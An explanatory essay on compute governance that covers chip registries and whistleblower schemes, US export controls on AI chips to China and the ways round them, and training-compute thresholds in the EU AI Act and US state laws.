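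The proposed countermeasures mostly track chips, money and people, because dispersing a training run leaves more evidence of all three. Dispersal wastes some computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total and would struggle to avoid a registry that covered most AI chips. Rahman would combine the registry with chips that can prove their approximate location, although most chips already in use lack this feature. Financial investigators could also look for large purchases split into small ones, as they do in money-laundering cases.

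A dispersed operation also needs more installation and maintenance staff, any of whom might report it. Rahman suggests a reward scheme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty. Baker and colleagues also think whistleblower programmes and checks on who has held each chip could work even where developers use fairly small clusters.

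Rahman's other main proposals are to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed when deciding whether its owner must register it, since memory limits the size of model that a site can handle, and to inspect suspect sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia have done with each other's nuclear facilities. The paper rates six measures against private groups and against states, and also rates the burden on everyone else:

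| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration thresholds that count memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

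Rahman recommends the first four rows and rejects the last two. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the differences between the two middle columns are plausible. A private company has to buy its chips on the open market and hire people who can safely go to the authorities. A government may not need the open market, and a whistleblower programme in one country cannot easily reach people working on a secret project in another. Rahman accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state, and relies on combining several with ordinary intelligence work.

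## Excludability and the concentrated chip supply

Excludability is how easily the holder of a resource can keep others from using it. Without it, finding a cluster does officials little good. Economists pair excludability with rivalry, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A resource with both properties, such as a sandwich, is a private good. A lighthouse is a public good because its light guides every passing ship and no ship uses it up. Sastry and colleagues class compute as a private good.

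To run a program on AI chips, a developer must either hold the chips or rent time on them from a cloud provider that does. Users send their instructions over a network. Whoever holds the chips controls that network and can unplug the cable as a last resort. Hackers sometimes get in, but unexplained use of electricity or computing can reveal them, and the holder can then cut off their access.

Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it. Governments want to decide who may hold chips and whom the holders may serve, but a holder in another country may have no reason to cooperate. Most of the trouble with export controls since 2022 comes from this gap between the control holders have and the control governments want.

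### The copy problem

It is much harder to keep people from using published data and algorithms than to keep them from using chips. Trask and colleagues (2020) call this the "copy problem". Copyright, contracts and criminal law help, but they work badly across borders. The report also warns that limits on sharing AI research could handicap law-abiding and domestic developers while foreign and criminal ones ignored them.

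The report's example is RSA, an encryption method that lets anyone scramble a message with a published key, while only the holder of a matching secret key can read it. The US government tried to restrict access to the method in the 1970s and failed. Keeping an algorithm secret works better than trying to recall one that is already public, but one theft ends the secrecy. The report predicts that frontier companies will reveal less about their algorithms than they once did. OpenAI disclosed far more about GPT-2 than about GPT-4.

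A trained model can be excludable or non-excludable. A company that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse customers, even though using the weights does not deplete them. Once the weights are public, no one can stop others from using them. This may be why the authors rated the excludability of trained models "medium", although they don't explain the rating.

Rivalry matters most when controls fail. A smuggler who gets 1,000 chips across a border must pay as much and take the same risk to get another 1,000, while a thief with one copy of a model's weights can make as many copies as they like.

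### Few makers

Withholding chips is easier when few companies can supply them. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (February 2024) described a supply chain with very few firms at several steps. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, relied on those machines and made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre graphics processors (GPUs).

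The report's 90% share for TSMC is a 2020 figure that covers only contract manufacturing (making chips to other companies' designs) at the 10-nanometre generation and finer. Samsung had the other 10%. Across all generations, the two companies together had 74.3%. Nvidia's share covers only GPUs, so it leaves out other types of chips that cloud companies design for their own data centres.

The paper also describes the supply chain as inelastic, because new firms find it very hard to enter and existing ones cannot raise output quickly. A buyer refused by one supplier therefore can't easily find another. Competition authorities in the UK and the US have looked at ways to bring more rivals into some of these markets. More competition would benefit buyers, but officials enforcing export controls would have more companies to watch.

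US export rules take advantage of the small number of advanced chip manufacturers. A Chinese company can design an AI chip without anyone's permission, but it needs a factory that can make it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires manufacturers and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, for example because the designer has US approval. The government can therefore rely on a few manufacturers to check chip designers instead of trying to monitor every designer itself.

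A revision in November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered outside a list of favoured countries can no longer qualify as "authorized", which will immediately disrupt business for Israeli firms without existing approval. A control at a step with so few suppliers also affects companies from friendly countries, because they have no other suppliers to use.

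The firms are few, but several of the most important are not American. The United States claims power over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule still applies to a controlled chip after it is built into a foreign-made server. This gives Washington broad power over foreign chipmakers, but only while they need American technology.

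### The uranium comparison

An appendix to the report works out its comparison between AI training and uranium enrichment in more detail:

| Nuclear technology | AI |
| --- | --- |
| Mining ore and making yellowcake | Making chips |
| Enriching uranium | Training a model |
| Low- or high-enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |
| Degree of enrichment | Operations per watt |
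| A centrifuge | An AI chip |
| An enrichment plant | A data centre |

These pairs aren't quite consistent. The chip first corresponds to uranium, the material being processed, and later to a centrifuge, the machine that processes it. The authors acknowledge this and note that chips actually process data. The centrifuge seems the better match because training doesn't use chips up, and a cluster that finishes one model in March can start another in April.

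Nuclear inspectors care about "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. It depends mainly on the state's enrichment capacity. An AI equivalent would be the time a cluster needs to train a given model. For example, 20,000 H100 chips would take 39 days to train GPT-4.

Much nuclear control is accounting. Officials record who produces nuclear material, where it goes, and how people use and dispose of it. They check these records with serial numbers, remote monitoring and international inspections. The authors think a similar system could in theory track chips from the factory to the data centre. They even see an advantage for compute, because some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each of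 those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The paper also gives several reasons why the comparison with uranium is weaker than it looks. Chips don't emit radiation, which would hamper inspectors as well as border guards, since many inspection methods rely on matching uranium's radiation to its chemical properties. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow range of uses, while a capable model has a great many, so rules on models could catch more harmless activity. Nuclear controls also grew piecemeal over decades, mostly in response to crises, and countries still argue about them.

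Those controls have not always worked, either. North Korea built its weapons partly through illegal supply networks. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" still gives the nonproliferation regime some of the credit for the fact that few countries have nuclear weapons and no terrorist has used one. That seems fair, but it is hard to say how much credit it deserves, because a bomb is difficult to build and most states have other reasons not to want one.

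The biggest difference from nuclear material is that released model weights let people skip the training, and the authors find no obvious nuclear parallel for this. Weights are the product of the expensive step, as enriched uranium is, but they are also a file, so a thief who steals one copy can make more. The authors conclude that companies need strong security for their weights, and that governments should have rules in place before powerful weights become widely available.

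### American export controls since 2022

US controls on China are the longest test so far of whether a government can withhold compute from a determined buyer. The October 2022 rules covered the most AI-relevant chips, and also the equipment and software needed to make advanced chips, so that China could not respond by buying the machines instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described the October 2023 revision as reinforcing the limits on both buying and making chips.

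The bureau issued two more rules in December 2024. They were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The rules added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The bureau also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to them, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

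In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), officials would have weighed the destination, the amount of computing and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. One aim was to stop chips sent to one country from ending up in another. The rule also covered the export of some model weights.

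After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that its replacement remained unclear. The administration formally withdrew the rule, including its controls on weights, only in November 2026, eighteen months later. The withdrawal isn't good evidence that officials judged chips easier to control than weights, because they dropped nearly the whole rule at once.

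In the meantime, exporters still needed licences for about 40 countries and for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). But the government also allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to Chinese customers case by case. Nvidia had stopped those sales by late 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Therefore, not every advanced chip that reached China after 2022 counts as a failure of the controls.

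### Smuggling and renting

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues listed three ways buyers were trying to get round the controls: smuggling chips, buying chips the rules did not cover, and renting computing from the cloud. Nearly three years later, Reuters reported in The Standard that Chinese companies had repeatedly found ways round the restrictions, and that diversion of legally exported chips was a recurring problem.

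Chip smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave no public record. Seizures and prosecutions give only a minimum, and a rise in them could mean either more smuggling or better policing. The proposed Chip Security Act, which would require makers to track chips they send abroad, is partly meant to provide better information.

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia and train a model on them there, without smuggling any into China. Lawyers at Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney write that the earlier rules stopped direct sales but arguably not this kind of remote use. Nvidia warned in July 2026 that a proposal to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business". Companies often give investors such warnings, but this one suggests that the trade was not small.

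In November 2026 the US government acted against the practice, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it gives large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

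The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,840 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) includes TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

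On the report's assumptions, 750 H100s would take nearly three years to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. A Chinese company that wanted to train a frontier model abroad would have to exceed the limit many times over or split the work. It could assemble 20,000 chips by renting just under the limit from each of 27 operators, though this would be less efficient. The rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads over a network. It isn't clear whether this would cover separate operators whose only connection is a common customer.

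Satellites will not help much with enforcement at this scale, because 750 H100s in Nvidia's eight-chip systems draw only about one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which the image search described earlier worked reliably. Officials will depend mostly on paperwork. To show that they did not know of a forbidden use, exporters must keep records of data centres' checks on their customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping.

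Operators may still rent out chips for systems that recommend products or posts if they report this to the bureau. But according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exception does not cover systems with generative models. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so officials enforcing the exception must know what a customer is running as well as who the customer is.

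The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. An operator who starts serving restricted customers with chips bought years ago needs permission. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face limits on future exports to them. American officials cannot easily switch off a data centre in another country, but its owner will want newer chips and, because the supply chain is concentrated, has few other places to buy them. Whether the threat of export limits works will not be clear until the deadline at the earliest.

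The government also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the end user has American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except in deals that involve only approved parties.

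### The defence bill

A government can loosen these rules as easily as it tightened them, and Congress wants to make loosening them harder. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to approve. The final text had not yet appeared and Congress still had to pass it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

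The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies selling Blackwell-standard chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. An earlier House version would instead have required the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences, which Congress could have blocked by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can normally veto a joint resolution, so this would have been a weak check on a president who favoured the sale.

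The AI Overwatch Act now also has provisions on renting. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the White House had added language against Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House but was not among the three the leaders agreed to include. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. That power is broader than the one used in the November rule, which controls the movement and use of chips and affects rental only through them.

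Under the MATCH Act, US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and then apply American controls directly to foreign companies. Negotiators softened the act's maintenance provision, so toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so.

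### What the leaks show

Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, but this does not refute the claim that compute is excludable, because every operator who rented to them could have refused. The United States lacked a clear rule that gave foreign operators a reason to refuse. It now has one, whether or not it works well.

Smuggling is closer to a real counterexample, because the chips end up with someone whom American officials cannot reach. But if the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, a steady flow of smuggled chips will meet a shrinking share of a frontier developer's needs. Chips do last for years, so a stockpile can build up. A buyer who wants a few hundred chips for a specialised model may also get them without much trouble. It is therefore much easier to exclude someone who needs 100,000 chips than someone who needs 500.

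Nobody can observe how much computing Chinese developers would have had without controls, so the controls' effect can't be measured directly. Nvidia's sales are a partial guide. In August 2026 the company put its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres near zero. Eastland reports $2.4 billion in sales of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. The figures may cover different products as well as different periods, but both are consistent with controls that largely stopped direct sales of the best chips. They leave out rented and smuggled computing.

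On this evidence, a government can make it slower, more expensive and riskier for a rival to get large amounts of compute, but it has not been able to cut off a large, rich country completely. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" did not claim that it could, and predicted most of these ways around the controls. But calling excludability "high" suggests firmer control than the record since 2022 supports, at least when a foreign government, rather than the chips' owner, is doing the excluding.

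### Chinese chipmaking

A separate Chinese supply chain would be a more serious problem for the report's argument than smuggling, because developers who could buy good domestic chips would not depend, as smugglers do, on companies that the United States can influence. The report calls this separation "decoupling" and warns that denying a country compute gives it a stronger reason to build its own.

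In 2023, before the report appeared, a Chinese manufacturer made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones, which added to fears that the controls were speeding up China's independence. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS replied that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022. Both views could be right, since the Chinese government may have had the same goal all along, while the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided. Paul Scharre, another analyst the report cites, argued that it would have been wiser to keep China dependent for longer.

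Huawei's site at Horinger had low computing capacity compared with Colossus 2, which suggests that Chinese chips had not caught up by late 2026, though one site can't represent a whole industry.

The report notes an argument that Chinese manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV machines by using other tools, though much less efficiently. That makes the supply and maintenance of older machines more important, since a less efficient process needs more of them. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has a strong interest in the wording of the MATCH Act's maintenance clause.

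Concentration can also work against the country that imposes the controls. China responded to the first rules with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking, and Chinese firms reportedly stockpiled equipment before new limits took effect. Critics of the controls also pointed to the economic cost for the United States and its allies, which gain a great deal from trade with China.

### Regulatory flight

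The report ends with research questions, including how far rules on compute will drive activity to places with weaker rules, which it calls "regulatory flight". The term covers both building supply chains without American parts and choosing the cloud provider least able to see what its customers are doing. The report also asks which measures are most vulnerable to this and how governments could reduce the problem.

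The shift to data centres in Southeast Asia is an example of the simpler kind. Licences that depend on the country of delivery encourage buyers to take delivery in a neighbouring country, and the addition of five countries in November 2026 could easily shift the trade to a sixth. The Commerce Secretary can add more, but only after officials notice where the chips have gone.

The rule on remote access is harder to escape this way because it depends on who owns the customer, so a Chinese company's subsidiary is covered wherever it rents computers. But ownership is easier to hide than a building, because a shell company or an intermediary that trains models for others can stand between the operator and the real customer. The rule covers such indirect access, but regulators have to detect it to enforce the rule.

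The report suggests finding ways to detect black-market chips in smaller countries. These countries are often caught between the great powers, and their governments may have little reason to look for the chips. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List. Some host governments may act on their own. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

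## Quantifiability and training-compute thresholds

Rules on compute, whether they limit chip exports or attach duties to large models, require a way to measure it. Sastry and colleagues call a resource quantifiable if people can easily measure it, report it and check the report. They apply the word to hardware capacity, meaning the number and quality of the chips someone has, and to the training compute of a particular model. The report deals mainly with capacity, but the best-known laws on advanced AI models use training compute, which is harder for an outsider to check.

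An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, but cannot tell from a finished model's weights how many operations were used to train it. To find out, officials need the records of the developer or of whoever owned the chips.

A simple formula connects the two quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

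Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, an A100 performs 312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in a week would take about 530,000 A100s at full speed, or nearly 1.8 million at 30% utilisation.

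### Measuring a training run

Developers can also estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, without any hardware records. For a Transformer, Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws approximates the total as six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Two of the six come from running the token through the model, and four from working out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

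Heim and Koessler prefer this method partly because it gives a figure before training starts. Large runs cost so much that companies plan them in detail, so a developer should know in advance whether a run will cross a legal threshold. It can then protect the weights from the first day of training.

Hardware records are more useful for checking what a developer has declared. Suppose a company declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but its cloud provider's records show that it rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 10²⁶ operations. The declaration could be true only if the chips ran at about 9% of their peak speed or spent most of the time on other work. That is quite possible, because developers use a lot of compute for experiments. The records therefore give officials an upper limit on the compute those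 chips could have supplied, and a reason to ask how it was used.

There is no standard way to measure training compute, and the main disagreement is over what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that scaling-law research relates a model's performance to its pre-training compute, so there is no good evidence for a threshold based on anything else. They also note that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, and if fine-tuning counted, each version would need a new measurement.

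The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning as well as pre-training, along with the compute developers use to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model). The difference mattered little in 2024, when training compute was growing about fourfold a year and a 14% error amounted to about five weeks of growth. But developers have since shifted compute towards post-training, and if that became most of the total, a count of pre-training alone would miss most of the compute used.

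Another weakness of counting operations is that the count ignores their precision. Developers increasingly train with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. A run then uses about the same number of operations but takes less time and money, so a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach even if the resulting model is no different. The American export rules largely avoid this problem because their measure of chip performance also accounts for precision.

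### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Sastry and colleagues defend a high threshold by pointing to its price. Buying enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations, they write, would cost "no less than $100 million at on-demand prices", which no consumer, university laboratory or start-up could afford. But the footnote behind this figure is the GPT-4 estimate described earlier, for a run with only a fifth as many operations. The sum is:

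2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) = 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 18.7 million chip-hours

18.7 million × $5.60 ≈ $105 million

The same calculation for 10²⁶ operations gives about $524 million. The footnote also uses the price for customers who reserve chips for three years, which is normally lower than the on-demand price in the main text. "No less than $100 million" is still true, but the paper's assumptions support a much higher minimum.

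Other reasonable assumptions give a much lower price. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, with H100s at $1.80 an hour, a rate they call "rather optimistic". If they used the same peak speed, their figure implies that the chips reach about 72% of it. The lower hourly rate accounts for a factor of about 3.1 in the gap between the two estimates, and higher utilisation for a further factor of 2.4.

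| Training compute | At $5.60 an hour and 30% utilisation | On Heim and Koessler's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ operations | $520,000 | $70,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | $52 million | $7 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | $524 million | $70 million |

A well-funded start-up could pay $70 million. Inflection, a young company at the time, had already reported a model above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2024. The claim that a threshold of 10²⁶ affects only large companies was therefore safe on the report's assumptions and doubtful on Heim and Koessler's. (Heim is a lead author of both papers, so the gap comes from the choice of inputs and not from rival schools of thought.)

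### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used both quantities. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. Its hardware threshold covered clusters in a single data centre with fast connections between the chips and a theoretical speed of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Owners had to report the location and computing power of these clusters.

A cluster at the hardware threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would contain about 101,000 H100s. At full speed, it would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds, or 11.6 days, to train a model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold. At 30% utilisation, it would need about 39 days. Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster, the report's example, has only a fifth of that speed, so its owner would not have had to report it. At 30% utilisation, it could still have trained a model of 10²⁶ operations in about 195 days, and the developer would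 have had to report the model.

Companies with models above the threshold also had to tell the government how they protected the models' weights. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not require companies to protect the weights, or to run the safety tests whose results they had to share. But a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the order appeared, so the rule was aimed at future models.

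President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, to define which models' weights the rule would control. The thresholds that still matter are those set in Europe and by individual US states.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the government, report on security and share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
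| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ operations | Follow export controls on model weights | Never enforced; withdrawn in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
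| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information and report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. It also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold can.

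The European threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can then try to show that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria such as the number of users or the quality of the training data.

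Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to the most advanced models at any given time, and conclude that the threshold would have to rise along with them. It has stayed at 10²⁵, which was at the frontier in 2024 but is now less than a tenth of the compute used to train the largest models. The Commission could raise the threshold or decide that models of this size still need watching, although the second option would fit the definition less well.

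The executive order set a lower threshold for biology for fear that a specialised model could help someone design a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this made sense. A compute threshold works only where more compute reliably produces a more capable model, and researchers have much less evidence of this for biological models than for language models. The quality of the data may matter more. Biological models also need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose ones, so a threshold low enough to cover them could apply to many organisations. At the prices above, 10²³ operations cost between $70,000 and about $500,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

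### Training compute as a proxy for risk

Compute thresholds use the number of training operations as a proxy for risk, and the dispute is about how good a proxy it is and what a regulator may reasonably do with it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues against thresholds on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate anyone's ability to predict which capabilities will appear at which scale. If nobody can predict what changes at 10²⁶ operations, there is no particular reason to set the threshold there.

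Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They describe training compute as correlating with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with the risk it poses, but each correlation is imperfect. Some models have become worse at certain tasks as they grew, though on some of these tasks performance improved again with further scaling. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

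The link between compute and risk weakens quickly when it depends on several imperfect correlations. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, the relationships were linear, and the errors at each link were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Differences in compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but the arithmetic shows why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" despite supporting thresholds.

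Training compute is a crude proxy for capability, but large differences in it are still informative. It varies by a factor of many thousands among notable models, and a model trained with 10²² operations is very unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁶ across a wide range of tasks. When compute differs only by a factor of three or so, it is a poor guide to which model is more capable, as the models that followed GPT-4 showed. A threshold is therefore much more useful for excluding the large majority of models than for assessing those close to it.

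Heim and Koessler want training-compute thresholds to work as an initial filter that identifies which models a regulator should examine. Evaluations of a model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs, and a developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a size that is a sensible reason for scrutiny but does not make a platform harmful.

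Measures other than training compute follow risk more closely, but regulators cannot use them early enough. A developer can fully test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. A company can also train a model to do better or worse on a particular test. Cutting training compute is a less attractive way to escape regulation, since with the same methods it produces a weaker model. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, which gradually makes any fixed threshold less reliable.

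Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they must go about it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, and they agree that it would need careful analysis of costs and benefits. A duty to register a model is a process rule. If the threshold is badly placed, some companies fill in unnecessary forms, while the government learns more about frontier models. The paper calls this downside "practically negligible" compared with the risks.

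Their argument works best for a rule like Executive Order 14110, which mainly required developers to report information. The European duties are also procedural, but testing a model and securing a data centre cost more than reporting information. Casper and colleagues respond to this kind of complaint by saying that the major developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list. That answers the complaint for OpenAI or Google, but not for a smaller company that crosses the threshold some years later. The argument also deals only with models that a threshold catches unnecessarily, not with dangerous small models that it misses.

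The critics' alternatives are fairly close to Heim and Koessler's position. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company where Hooker headed a research laboratory, recommends using other measures alongside or instead of compute, thresholds that change over time, and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and Koessler also support complementary measures and regular updates. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a crude number is good enough to start with. It probably is for a duty to notify, but it is much harder to defend for a ban or a licence, and Heim and Koessler would not normally let compute alone decide either.

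Another objection, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that thresholds give companies one more reason to use less compute, when small firms, academics and Chinese developers under export controls are already working hard to do so. Sastry and colleagues had considered this incentive and expected it to matter little, since efficiency is already so valuable. This is plausible for a company that can save tens of millions of dollars on a run. The incentive could matter more to a developer whose planned run is only slightly above the threshold, because a small cut in compute would avoid all the duties with little loss of capability.

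The newsletter Transformer defended compute thresholds in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model. It argued that dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in the most advanced models, which had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, has since broken that pattern. But a threshold can work without ranking models perfectly, because it fails only if a leading model falls below it. The largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could use far less compute than its rivals and still exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵.

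### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed compute threshold set at the frontier falls behind it as training runs grow. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed models trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations above the frontier, those with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ at it, and smaller ones below. A threshold above the frontier focuses on models whose abilities nobody has yet seen, but may miss some that are already dangerous. A lower one leaves a wider margin of safety but burdens more companies whose models turn out to be harmless. The largest runs have since grown, so a threshold of 10²⁶ now covers existing models as well as future ones, without any legislator having decided to widen its scope.

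In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and two with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to increase every year.

They start with the total computing power available for AI, which they assume will multiply by about 4.1 each year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They then assume that developers will use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023.

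The weights are subjective, as the authors say, and developers may not keep dividing their compute as they have in the past. If they continue to shift compute toward reasoning and experiments, fewer models will cross a threshold based on pre-training compute. However, Epoch AI's list includes only notable models, which tends to make the forecast too low, especially for models well below the frontier.

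The number of models the law covers will also differ from the number above the threshold. Some models above it will be available only in China, where neither European nor American rules apply. The AI Act may not cover certain image and video generators, or models that were on the market before August 2025. But it may cover companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out. The forecast of 165 models suggests that a small European office may soon have far more models to supervise than it did in 2025, but it does not predict the office's caseload.

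As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for the richest companies in the world will apply to more companies. If the amount of computing a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028, which many ordinary companies could afford.

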